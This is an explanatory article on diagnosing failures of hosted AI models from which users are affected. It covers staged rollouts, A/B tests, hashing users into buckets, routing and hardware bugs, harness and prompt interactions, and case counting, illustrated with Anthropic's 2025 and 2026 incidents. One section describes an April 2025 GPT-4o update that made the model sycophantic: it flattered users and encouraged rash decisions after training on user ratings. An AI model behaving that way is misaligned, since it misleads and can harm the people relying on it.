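# Diagnosing AI model failures from the pattern of affected users: staged rollouts, A/B tests and user subsets

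## Why users of one named model get different systems

A hosted model is an AI model that people use through a company's servers, under a name that stays the same while parts of the system behind it change. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models mostly work this way. When a hosted model starts to fail, usually only some of its users are affected. The product they use, the hardware that handled their requests, their settings, their country and the day they received an update are all evidence about the cause, much as the addresses of sick people are evidence about the source of an epidemic.

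In August and early September 2025, some people using Claude Sonnet 4 got noticeably worse answers, while most noticed nothing. Anthropic described the affected share as "a small percentage" of requests in its status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025). At the worst hour, on August 31, one bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Both groups had requested the same model by name. The model itself was sound in this case, but the fact that only some users were affected doesn't prove it, because requests for one named model can go to different systems.

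### From the request to the answer

Two people who send the same question to the same named model at the same moment can reach different systems. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) treat the name as a pointer to a configuration that the company puts together at request time, and that can vary with the user, region, account tier and request path (*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*). The two requests can be handled differently at any of the layers below.

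Users of the same model may get different systems because they use different products. A web app, a coding tool and the API (which lets programs send requests directly to a model) can all use one model, but each product wraps it in its own harness, the software that manages the model's context, tools and settings. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic traced a month of complaints to three changes in its coding tool Claude Code and two related products, and found the API unaffected (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). One change contained a harness bug. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, the harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The bug did not affect users who never left a session idle that long. Users' habits also matter in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. When a conversation nearly fills the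 space the model can read at once, the harness asks for a summary and starts afresh from it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an account of the Codex team's own investigation, reports that performance fell as these summaries accumulated within a session.

Account settings also differ between users. Claude Code lets users choose how long the model reasons before answering, and on March 4, 2026 Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium. Most users kept the new default, but those who raised it again got the longer reasoning back. Some products also have a memory feature that adds notes from a user's earlier conversations to the model's input, so the model receives different text from two people who type the same question.

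The company then places its system prompt, a set of instructions that the user rarely sees, before the user's message. On April 16 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that capped the length of the model's messages. Its engineers later ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop for two models. People who used those models through the API never had that line added to their prompts.

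A router chooses which group of servers handles each request. The 16% figure above came from a routing error that sent requests to the wrong type of server. Routers can also choose between versions of a model with different weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to a given input. Two users of the same named model can get different weights while a company is partway through replacing them.

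The weights give a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampler picks one. Settings such as temperature, which controls how often less likely tokens get picked, may differ between products. Because the pick is partly random, our two users can get different answers even with identical settings, and a single odd reply is weak evidence of anything. Samplers can also have bugs. In Codex, a mistake in the code that restricted which tokens the sampler could choose made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Tibo says it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

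The serving software can also change a model's output while the model's name stays the same. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts that can do this: quantization (storing the weights with less numerical precision to save memory), the program that runs the model, its low-level arithmetic routines and its caches. Output also depends on how many requests a server processes together, which changes with how busy the service is. Answers can therefore vary even at temperature zero, where the sampler should always take the most likely token. Many differences between systems turn out to be harmless. For example, the Codex team found that one version of its interface had added two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools, and concluded after analysis that they did not affect performance.

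The last layer is the hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. One of the 2025 bugs was a faulty configuration of servers with Google's chips, which corrupted output for some requests but could not affect those that ran elsewhere. OpenAI tested Codex on each type of hardware in its fleet, found that some older machines gave slightly weaker results, and retired those machines.

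### How companies hand out a change

Some of these differences are accidental, but companies create many others on purpose because releasing a change to everyone at once is risky. Their basic tool is the feature flag, a switch that turns a change on or off for chosen users without a new software release. Flags let a company run a staged rollout, in which a growing share of users receives the change.

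*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes staged rollouts at Uber. An engineer first chooses a target population, such as US users with version 2.0 of the Android app. On the first day, 1% of them get the new feature, and the system compares their data with data from a control group, another 1% who keep the old version. The other 98% also keep the old version but are left out of the analysis. If nothing looks wrong, the share with the feature rises to 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100%, with a day at each stage. If the system detects a significant difference between the groups, it alerts the developers, and either they or the system can turn the feature off for everyone. At 100% there is no longer a control group, so a clean comparison is no longer possible.

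Such a schedule assumes that the feature stays the same from the first stage to the last. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) notes that, strictly speaking, an updated feature should start a new rollout. If a team adds a fix partway through, users who joined early and users who joined late have different experiences of what is recorded as one change.

In an A/B test, a platform randomly assigns users to two or more versions and holds the split for a set period to find out which version does better. A staged rollout uses the same mechanism, but mainly to check whether a change breaks anything. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more A/B tests a year. If each test lasts two weeks, a platform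 that runs 10,000 a year has nearly 400 under way at any moment.

Some companies also keep a holdout group, a random set of users from whom they withhold new features, often for a long time, as *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes. Once everyone else has a change, the company can still compare them with users who don't.

The assignment itself is simple arithmetic. According to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), the company already used Statsig's platform for tests and flags when it decided to buy the firm. Statsig's *How Evaluation Works* sets out the steps. Each experiment or flag rule has its own random string, called a salt. The software combines the salt with the user's ID, runs the result through a hash function (a fixed procedure that turns any text into a large, random-looking number), and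 takes the remainder after division by 10,000:

bucket = hash(salt, user ID) mod 10,000

A 10% rollout then covers 1,000 of the 10,000 buckets. The same user always lands in the same bucket for a given rule, so if a company cuts a rollout from 50% to zero and then restores it to 50%, the same half of its users gets the change again. A different experiment has a different salt, which reshuffles users unless an administrator copies the old salt to reuse the groups.

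Two details can mislead an investigator. The ID may belong to an organization, in which case colleagues share a version and will confirm each other's impressions. An empty ID also goes through the same formula as any other, so all requests without an ID fall into one bucket.

Before using the hash, the software may apply other rules: a list of named users who always get the change, a holdout, or conditions such as country, app version or plan. In an example from Cloudflare's *Percentage rollouts*, a rule selects customers on the enterprise plan and then serves the new version to 10% of them.

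Flags accumulate over time, and the Codex team removed more than 60 during its investigation and started removing 80 more. Sixty independent on-off switches allow 2⁶⁰ combinations, about a billion billion, although only a tiny fraction would occur. Employees often have a combination that no customer has. Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the idle-session bug partly because an experiment was running for internal users only. OpenAI moved its whole staff onto the customers' setup until the Codex investigation was over.

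### Random assignment, choice and circumstance

A hash does not depend on what users ask, how long their conversations run or what language they write in. With enough users, the people in different sets of buckets will therefore be similar in these and other ways, known and unknown, apart from chance differences. If failures are more common in the group with the new version, by more than chance would explain, the likely cause is the new version or something introduced with it.

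The inference is weaker when users choose which version they get. After a bad release in 2025, OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it planned, in some cases, to let interested users opt in to an early "alpha" version. Such volunteers probably use the product more, try harder things with it and complain more readily. If they report twice as many failures as everyone else, the new version may be worse, or the volunteers may be more critical. Their enthusiasm is a confounder because it differs between the compared groups and could by itself produce the difference in failures. Country and subscription plan can also confound a comparison, since people in different countries write in different languages and people on expensive plans tend to bring bigger tasks.

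Statistical adjustment does not reliably correct for non-random comparisons. Pandora, the music service, varied its advertising at random for 21 months, which gave researchers a benchmark for checking other methods. Methods that relied on non-random comparisons, some with elaborate controls, often gave biased estimates of the advertising's long-term effect. Sigerson and colleagues note that these methods sometimes got even the direction of the effect wrong.

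Many real rollouts mix the two kinds of assignment. In Cloudflare's example, the enterprise customers who get the new version are chosen at random, so comparing them with other enterprise customers is sound. Comparing the same 10% with users on a free plan also picks up every difference between large firms and casual users.

In a natural experiment, something other than the investigator exposes some people to a change and leaves similar people unexposed, which can come close to random assignment. The classic example is John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. Two firms, the Southwark and Vauxhall Company and the Lambeth Company, piped water into the same districts of south London, often to neighboring houses. Both drew sewage-contaminated water from the Thames within the city until 1852, when Lambeth moved its intake upstream. Snow found out which firm supplied the houses where people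 had died, testing the water for salt when residents didn't know. His *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855) reports that in the first seven weeks of the epidemic, 315 people died per 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, compared with 37 per 10,000 supplied by Lambeth. The comparison is persuasive because both firms served rich and poor people in large and small houses. If Lambeth had supplied only wealthy streets, the same figures would have been much weaker evidence about the effect of the water.

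Hosted models produce situations of this sort when, for example, a user's request happens to go to one type of chip and not another. As in London, the quality of the comparison depends on how well the two groups are mixed. They are poorly mixed if the older machines mostly serve one region or one plan. The Codex team looked at how often users came back, broken down by hardware and other factors, but it also ran the same tests on each type of machine, so differences between users could not explain the test results.

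### New weights arrive in stages too

Users of one named model often have different weights, so the opening argument that faulty weights would fail for everybody does not always hold. OpenAI tries a new model on a small number of ChatGPT users in an A/B test before launch. In April 2025 one such test went well, and the company began releasing new weights for GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI's early assessment was that a combination of training changes caused this, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the old weights, which took about 24 hours.

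The model was called GPT-4o throughout, but what users got under that name changed. A few users had the new weights during the test, a growing share had them on Thursday and Friday, and the release was complete by Saturday. From Sunday night the new weights ran under a different system prompt, and from Monday the old weights came back. If two friends had compared answers on Thursday evening, one fawning and one sober, they would have seen a failure that affected only some users, because the fault was in the new weights and not everyone had them yet.

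*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes eight successive models that Meta deployed for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger after July 2024. Meta compared new models with a baseline in seven-day tests on randomly sampled groups of users, so people using the same feature were talking to different models during each test.

A failure that affects only some users may still come from the model's weights. But even when the affected users are exactly those who received a new model, the weights may not be the cause, because other changes may have come with it. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's account of its code-suggestion models, describes a test in which one group got a new model together with changes to the editor software that displays its suggestions. That group dismissed 10.06% fewer suggestions per user,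 but the result was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. In a separate test, Microsoft kept the model fixed and only stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, and dismissals fell by 22.40%. The baselines differ, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but the second test shows that a change to the editor alone can cause a drop that a reader might have credited to the new weights.

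## What each rival cause predicts about who is affected

An investigator who suspects a model's new weights can nearly always find supporting facts, such as complaints that began in the week of the release, even when another change released with the weights is to blame. Listing the possible causes first, along with the users each one should affect, helps because causes that could explain the same complaints often affect different users.

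Epidemiologists had to choose between two such explanations when they found that women taking replacement estrogen had a much higher risk of endometrial cancer, a cancer of the womb lining. Estrogen might cause the cancer, or it might cause bleeding that sent women to a doctor, who then found cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer. As Rothman and Greenland explain in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005), the two theories predicted that different women would be most at risk. If estrogen caused the cancer, the risk should rise the longer women took it. If it only led to earlier detection, the risk should be highest for women who had just started, because the bleeding tends to begin early. The association turned out to be the same for short-term and long-term users. This contradicted the detection theory, which Rothman and Greenland consider refuted for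 all but a small fraction of cases, although it also wasn't the rise that the causal theory predicted.

The same question applies to hosted models, because a news story about a model's decline can lead people to report faults they would otherwise have ignored.

### Listing the causes and their predictions

Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles first written for CIA analysts, describes a procedure for this in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Analysts should list all the reasonable hypotheses and ask what they would expect to see, and not to see, if each were true. They then put the hypotheses and the evidence in a matrix and take one item of evidence at a time, asking how well it fits each hypothesis. Heuer warns against picking the most likely explanation first and then checking whether the evidence supports it, because it usually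 will, and most of that evidence also fits other explanations. The most likely hypothesis is usually the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it.

Investigators need some data before they can think of possible causes. In CDC's *Lesson 6*, a guide from the US public health agency, epidemiologists confirm that an outbreak exists and describe the cases before they develop hypotheses. With a hosted model, the first complaints can suggest causes, but investigators should write down what each cause predicts before anyone breaks the failures down by group. Otherwise they can easily decide afterwards that their favored cause predicted whatever they found.

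The table below gives predictions for seven causes. A cohort is a group of users who received the same version over the same period. "Even" means the failure rate should be about the same in every group.

| Cause | Date | Cohort | Product | Hardware | Settings | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights for everyone | Jump at release | Even | All products that use the model | Even | Even | Even | Even, unless the fault concerns one language |
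| New weights for a cohort | Rise as the rollout grows | Only users with the new weights | Every product in the rollout | Even | Even | Even, unless the rollout goes by country | Even, unless the fault concerns one language |
| Changed system prompt or harness | Jump when the product changes | Even, unless the change is staged | Only the changed product | Even | Even, unless the change depends on a setting | Even | Even |
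| Routing or hardware fault | Start at a server change; may vary with load | Even | Uneven if products use different servers | Concentrated on the faulty servers or route | Even | May follow server regions | Even, apart from regional effects |
| User settings or memory | Different start for each user | Even | Only products with the feature | Even | Concentrated in one setting, or in users with memory on | Even | Even |
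| Changed user behavior | Follows outside events, such as a school term | Even | Wherever those users are | Even | Even | May differ | May differ |
| More reporting without more failures | Reports jump after publicity; measured failures stay flat | Reports even | Reports follow publicity | Reports even | Reports even | Reports follow news coverage | Reports follow news coverage |

These entries describe the simplest form of each cause. A company with release logs can replace them with exact entries that show, for example, which 5% of users got a change and at what hour. If failures occur in only one product, its prompt or harness is the likely cause. xAI gave this kind of explanation after its Grok bot posted antisemitic messages on X in July 2025.

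An entry of "even" is also a testable prediction. If faulty new weights have gone to everyone, API users should be seeing failures too. A lack of complaints from them is evidence against the weights being the cause, provided that they would have noticed and reported failures.

The table is also meant for cases where only one thing has gone wrong. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in 2026 affected different users at different times, and the first two overlapped. The lower default for reasoning lasted from March 4 to April 7, and the idle-session bug from March 26 to April 10. For the next six days none of the changes was in force, at least for users with the fixed version. The new line in the system prompt then affected Claude Code users until April 20. Together, the complaints looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, which matches no single row of the table. Splitting them by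 date first would have given several periods, most with a simpler pattern.

### When evidence can choose between causes

Diagnosticity is how much a piece of evidence changes the relative likelihood of the hypotheses. Heuer's example is a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because many illnesses cause fever. A sudden start to the complaints also does little to identify the cause, because most of the causes in the table can produce one. But few of them predict that failures will be concentrated on one type of chip, so finding such a concentration would eliminate most of the list.

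The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

L = P(pattern given cause 1) / P(pattern given cause 2)

The top of the fraction is the probability of the observed pattern if cause 1 is the true one, and the bottom is its probability if cause 2 is. If L is 1, the pattern is equally likely under both causes and doesn't help to choose between them. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes how CIA analysts tried updating their estimates with the rule R = P × L, where P is the odds before the evidence and R is the odds after it. Suppose an analyst puts the odds of war at 1 to 4, then learns that foreign troops have moved to the border. If the move is twice as likely before a war as otherwise, L is 2 and the odds become 1 to 2.

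The starting odds can come from the record of past failures. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined failures reported by users of open-source models and found that configuration and environment problems were the most probable causes in the 239 cases of incorrect behavior. This is a reason to start with odds that favor configuration, but a weak one for hosted models, because their users don't set up the software themselves.

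### A worked example

Suppose a company checks 200 conversations in its app and finds 20 failures, then checks 200 API calls and finds 1. The app and the API use the same weights, but only the app adds the company's system prompt. (The numbers are invented.)

One hypothesis is that the weights fail equally often everywhere. The common rate that fits best is 21 failures in 400, or 5.25%. The other hypothesis is that the app and the API have separate rates, and the best fit is then 10% for the app and 0.5% for the API. If each conversation independently has probability p of failing, the probability of a particular series with k failures in n conversations is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The ratio is therefore:

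L = (0.10²⁰ × 0.90¹⁸⁰ × 0.005 × 0.995¹⁹⁹) / (0.0525²¹ × 0.9475³⁷⁹) ≈ 60,000

The observed pattern is about 60,000 times as probable with these separate rates as with the common one.

That figure is too high because the rates were estimated from the same data used to test them. Two separate rates can match any chance difference between the groups, so they always fit at least as well as one common rate. Even if the app and the API were equally reliable, this method would almost always give a ratio above 1.

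One remedy is to fix the rates before looking at the data. Another is to average over all the rates that each hypothesis allows, including those that fit badly. If we treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand, the ratio falls to about 1,550, which is still strong evidence that the app and the API differ. The evidence would be weaker if a few users accounted for many of the 20 failures, because the calculation treats all 400 results as independent.

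A faulty app prompt and a flaw in the weights that appears only under that prompt both predict failures in 10% of app conversations and 0.5% of API calls. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is therefore exactly 1, and observing these rates doesn't change the odds between them. Checking another million conversations of the same kinds would measure the rates more precisely but leave the ratio at 1.

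Zlotnick describes a similar difficulty. A big power that has been threatening a small neighbor might move troops to the border because it plans to invade or because it only wants to frighten the neighbor. If the earlier threats have already ruled out a peaceful explanation, the likelihood ratio L is close to 1, and the troop movement hardly changes the odds of invasion, even though it looks like strong evidence.

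### Why "weights or configuration" is often a false choice

The flaw that appears only under one prompt is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the weights depends on the configuration around them. Rothman and Greenland illustrate interactions with yellow shanks, a trait that certain strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds some of the birds white corn, concludes that diet causes it. The trait requires both the strain and the diet, but each farmer identifies only the cause that varied on their farm.

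The comparison between the app and the API has the same limitation. Both use the same weights, so the weights cannot explain the difference, even if they are flawed. Someone who compared the app before and after a change of weights, with the prompt unchanged, might blame the weights for the same failures.

Such interactions do occur. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a model's habit of mentioning goblins to training rewards for one personality. The habit was most common under that personality's prompt. Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, provide many more examples. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues ran five models in several harnesses. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in a harness called OpenHands but only 19 in one called PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. Each result comes from one scored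 run per task, so small gaps may be noise, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The run logs suggest how such differences arise. The PI harness has no default time limit on commands, so a hung command can block a run indefinitely, but GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most of its commands. The OpenHands harness stops a run when a model keeps repeating the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had repeatedly sent an edit command with no content. On one such task, Kimi had worked out a design but was stopped before writing any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses. That failure required both Kimi's malformed command and OpenHands' stopping rule.

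Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, looked for failures of this kind in 3,037 actively discussed bug reports about four open-source agent tools. In 255 of them (8.4%), a particular model behavior led to a failure because of how the harness handled it. The share among all bugs may differ, since puzzling bugs probably attract more discussion. When a model gave a tool an unexpected argument, LangChain usually crashed (11 of 12 cases), while Gemini-CLI most often retried in a loop (13 of 29).

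Users and developers also disagreed about what to fix. Users complained about the harness or proposed a change to it in 168 of the 255 cases, and in 19 cases users pointed to the harness but developers blamed the model. One user complained that Codex had overwritten changes to a file and suggested that the harness check the file's version first. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried such a check and that the problem needed to be fixed in the model.

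The model and the harness can interact and still differ in importance. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), switching among 12 models in one harness moved scores by 16.8 percentage points, while switching harnesses under one model moved them by 4.9 to 7.2. Part of that gap may come from comparing so many models, since a larger group tends to have a wider range. The result is a reason to expect the model to matter more for overall ability, but it is a poor guide to the cause of a sudden failure, which may be a small change in either component.

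### The two-by-two swap test

To separate the explanations, an investigator has to create combinations that users don't currently get. Suppose the company in the worked example replaced both the weights and the app's prompt last week, and has kept the old versions. It can run the same requests through all four combinations of old or new weights and old or new prompt. The table shows the failure rates to expect under three explanations, all of which predict the 10% rate that the company found in the app and the 0.5% rate it found in the API.

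| Weights | App prompt | New prompt fails with any weights | New weights fail with either app prompt | Only the new pair fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Old | New | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| New | Old | 0.5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| New | New | 10% | 10% | 10% |

All three explanations predict the same rate for the combination app users now get, in the bottom row, so the investigator needs the two middle rows to distinguish them. To measure the interaction between the two changes, the investigator takes the rate for the new pair, subtracts the rates for the two mixed pairs, and adds back the rate for the old pair. If only the new pair fails, the result is 10 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 9.5 percentage points. Under the other two explanations, it is zero.

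If only the new prompt and new weights together fail, restoring either the old prompt or the old weights would prevent 95% of the failures. A successful rollback therefore doesn't show that the restored component was the only cause. The blame also can't be divided into shares that add up to 100%. Rothman and Greenland show this with hypothetical cancer rates: 12 cases per 100,000 person-years among people who both smoke and drink, 3 among those who only drink and 4 among those who only smoke. Among people who do both, removing smoking would prevent 9 of the 12 cases (75%), and removing drinking would prevent 8 (67%).

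The choice of test requests matters as much as the design. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, measured how often combinations of models and harnesses finished a task normally and left a result that could be graded, whether right or wrong. For each pair they calculated an interaction residual, the part of its completion rate that the averages don't predict:

residual = pair's rate − model's average − harness's average + overall average

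The model Kimi K2.7 in the Codex harness scored 17.6 points below the prediction on a set of software-repair tasks and 14.4 points above it on a test of planning over long contexts. Across all six benchmarks its residual was only 0.1, because the differences canceled out. A swap test on a broad mixture of tasks could miss an interaction in the same way, so the test should include the kinds of request that users complained about. It should also count the particular failure they reported, because *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that a new harness often changes the type of failure more than the total number of failures.

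Anthropic came close to a two-by-two test in April 2026, when its engineers ran prompt ablations on both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7. The 3% drop associated with the line that capped message length appeared on both models, which suggests that the harm did not depend on which of the two was used. Anthropic found that the line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so the harm did depend on the rest of the prompt. Several weeks of testing before the release had found no decline, but with a narrower set of evaluations.

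## Counting the affected: requests, sessions and users

Likelihood ratios and swap tests both need failure rates. To calculate one, an investigator has to decide what counts as a failure, whether to count requests, sessions or users, and what total to divide by. These choices can change the result greatly. The routing error that weakened Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in its worst hour, but it reached about 30% of Claude Code users.

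### Three bugs at once

Anthropic attributed the episode to three overlapping bugs in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), published on September 17, 2025. The routing bug came first. On August 5, Anthropic's routers began sending some shorter requests to servers it had set up to let Sonnet 4 read up to a million tokens at once. Those requests got worse answers, although Anthropic did not explain why. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent many more short requests to those servers. The bug also misrouted some requests made through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

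The corruption bug began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimization meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Some people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

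The compiler bug affected how the sampler finds the most likely tokens. Claude's sampler usually keeps just enough of the most likely tokens to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability, then picks one of them at random. The model is too big for one chip, so the TPUs have to sort probabilities spread across dozens of chips. To save time, they used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only about very unlikely tokens.

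In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished when the temperature was zero. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Steps that should have matched could then differ on which token was most probable, and that token was dropped. Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause.

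The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the approximate method, which returned completely wrong results with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could appear or disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

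| Bug | Models | Platforms | Dates in 2025 | Published share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own, Bedrock, Vertex AI | From August 5 (Bedrock from August 12, Vertex AI from August 27). Fix began September 4 and reached Bedrock last, by September 18 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour; at most 0.18% on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
| Corruption | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own | August 25 to 28 for both Opus models, to September 2 for Sonnet 4 | None |
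| Compiler | Haiku 3.5; probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic's own | From August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both). Rolled back September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 | None |

Anthropic never managed to reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there too as a precaution.

### Deciding what counts as a case

Epidemiologists begin with a case definition, a fixed set of criteria for deciding whether someone has the condition. The CDC recommends simple, objective criteria, such as a fever of at least 40°C, and limits on time, place and person. For the corruption bug, a case could be any answer from Anthropic's own platform between August 25 and September 2 that contains Thai or Chinese characters even though the user wrote only in English and had no reason to expect another script. Two engineers would agree about nearly every answer,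 and a program could do most of the counting, but a complaint that Claude "got dumber" is much harder to classify.

The definition must leave out the suspected cause. CDC's example is an illness that may be linked to the west wing of a building. If investigators count only sick people who worked in the west wing, they can't find out whether people there were at greater risk. Similarly, if engineers suspect TPUs and count only the corrupted answers that came from TPUs, all of their cases will involve TPUs whatever the real cause is.

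Anthropic's percentages for the routing bug measure exposure, meaning requests that reached the wrong servers. Exposure is worth counting once the cause is known, but it isn't a failure rate. Some misrouted requests presumably got good answers, and any model gives bad answers to some correctly routed requests.

A case definition can be loose or strict. CDC's *Lesson 1* defines a suspected case of rubella as any generalized rash that comes on suddenly. This catches nearly all rubella, but also measles and drug allergies. Investigators looking for the source of a *Salmonella* outbreak do better to count only laboratory-confirmed cases, since many things cause diarrhea. Loose definitions help early on, when nobody knows what the problem looks like, and strict ones are better for testing a particular explanation. For the corruption bug, "broken code" would be a loose criterion because models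 write broken code anyway. Stray Thai characters would be a strict criterion, but would miss many cases.

Definitions also change during an investigation. In 1989 doctors encountered a new syndrome that combined severe muscle pain with a high count of one type of white blood cell. To count a patient as a case, health officials first required at least 2,000 of these cells per cubic millimeter of blood. They later lowered the threshold to 1,000 but also required muscle pain bad enough to limit daily activities. An exercise in CDC's *Lesson 6* applies both definitions to the same seven patients. Each definition gives four cases, but only three patients meet both.

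Anthropic's list of affected models grew in a similar way. *30th August 2025* (Willison, 2025), a blog post, quotes the company's first notice, which described 56.5 hours of lower quality on Opus 4.1. Anthropic announced problems with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 on September 9 and added Opus 3 on September 12. Plotting the number of affected models by announcement date would have made the problem appear to spread while Anthropic was fixing it. To avoid this, an investigator who changes the definition of "affected" should recount the earlier data.

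### Choosing the unit and the denominator

A count of cases means little without the total they came from. Pennsylvania had over 12 times as many births as Delaware in 2003, but its birth rate was lower, at 11.4 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 compared with 13.8 in Delaware. The CDC uses this example to show why investigators should compare rates rather than counts.

Anthropic's figures for the routing bug have different denominators. The 0.8% and 16% are shares of requests to Sonnet 4, and the 16% covers a single hour. The 30% is a share of the Claude Code users who made requests during the incident, over a period that Anthropic didn't date exactly. The 0.18% is the highest share of Sonnet 4 requests affected on Bedrock, and the figure of under 0.0004% is a share of requests on Vertex AI over about three weeks. Claude Code users and Vertex AI customers could therefore have given conflicting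 but accurate reports of Sonnet 4's quality that month.

Requests are usually the best unit for locating a fault, because each one takes a particular route to a particular machine. Users are better for judging how many people had a bad experience. Sessions fall in between, and counting them requires a rule for when one ends. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020), a study of Google's office software, treats Gmail users as inactive if more than 30 minutes pass between requests, because 99% of the gaps between a user's requests were shorter.

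### From a share of requests to a share of users

Suppose each request has the same probability p of going to the wrong server, regardless of what happened to the others. One request escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n of a user's requests escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one goes wrong is therefore:

share of users affected = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.8% of requests are affected and a user sends 45, the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − 0.992⁴⁵, or about 30%. Anthropic reported that share of affected users for Claude Code. Forty-five requests is not many for a coding tool, which may send a new one each time the model reads a file or runs a command.

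| Requests per user | Users affected if p = 0.8% | Users affected if p = 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 29% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 83% |
| 45 | 30% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

So 0.8% and 30% are compatible, but a typical user didn't necessarily send 45 requests. The true rate varied over the month, and two requests in the worst hour would have produced almost the same share. Users also differ in how many requests they send. If half of them send 5 and the other half 85, the average is still 45, but the affected share falls from 30% to 27%, because many of the extra failures among heavy users are repeats for someone already counted.

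The same arithmetic can make one product look worse than another when they are equally reliable. If each user sends 5 requests in a chat app and 45 in a coding tool, and 0.8% of requests go wrong in both, then 4% of the app's users and 30% of the tool's users are affected. In a survey of whether users had been affected, the coding tool would look nearly eight times as bad.

### When one bad request leads to another

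The formula treats every request as independent, but Anthropic's routing was "sticky": once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. This may not change the share of requests that go wrong, but it changes which users are affected.

If 1,000 users send 45 requests each and 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, 360 of the 45,000 requests are misrouted. The table shows what to expect if the router chooses a server for each request, for each session, or once for each user.

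| When the router chooses a server | Users affected | Misrouted requests per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| For every request | 303 | 1.2 |
| Once per session, with five sessions of nine requests | 39 | 9.1 |
| Once per user | 8 | 45 |

An engineer who monitored only the share of misrouted requests would see 0.8% in every row. In the first row, about 300 people each get a bad answer or two, which many will put down to chance. In the last row, eight people get bad answers every time they use the product, and the other 992 never see the problem.

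If routing is perfectly sticky within a session, n in the formula should be the number of sessions. At a constant 0.8%, it would take 45 sessions per user to affect 30% of users, or about 1.5 sessions a day from August 5 to September 4. Some programmers use Claude Code that much, but many users probably don't, so the higher rates after August 29 may account for much of the 30%. Anthropic didn't publish how many misrouted messages each affected user had, so the 30% could include many people with one bad answer and a smaller number with dozens.

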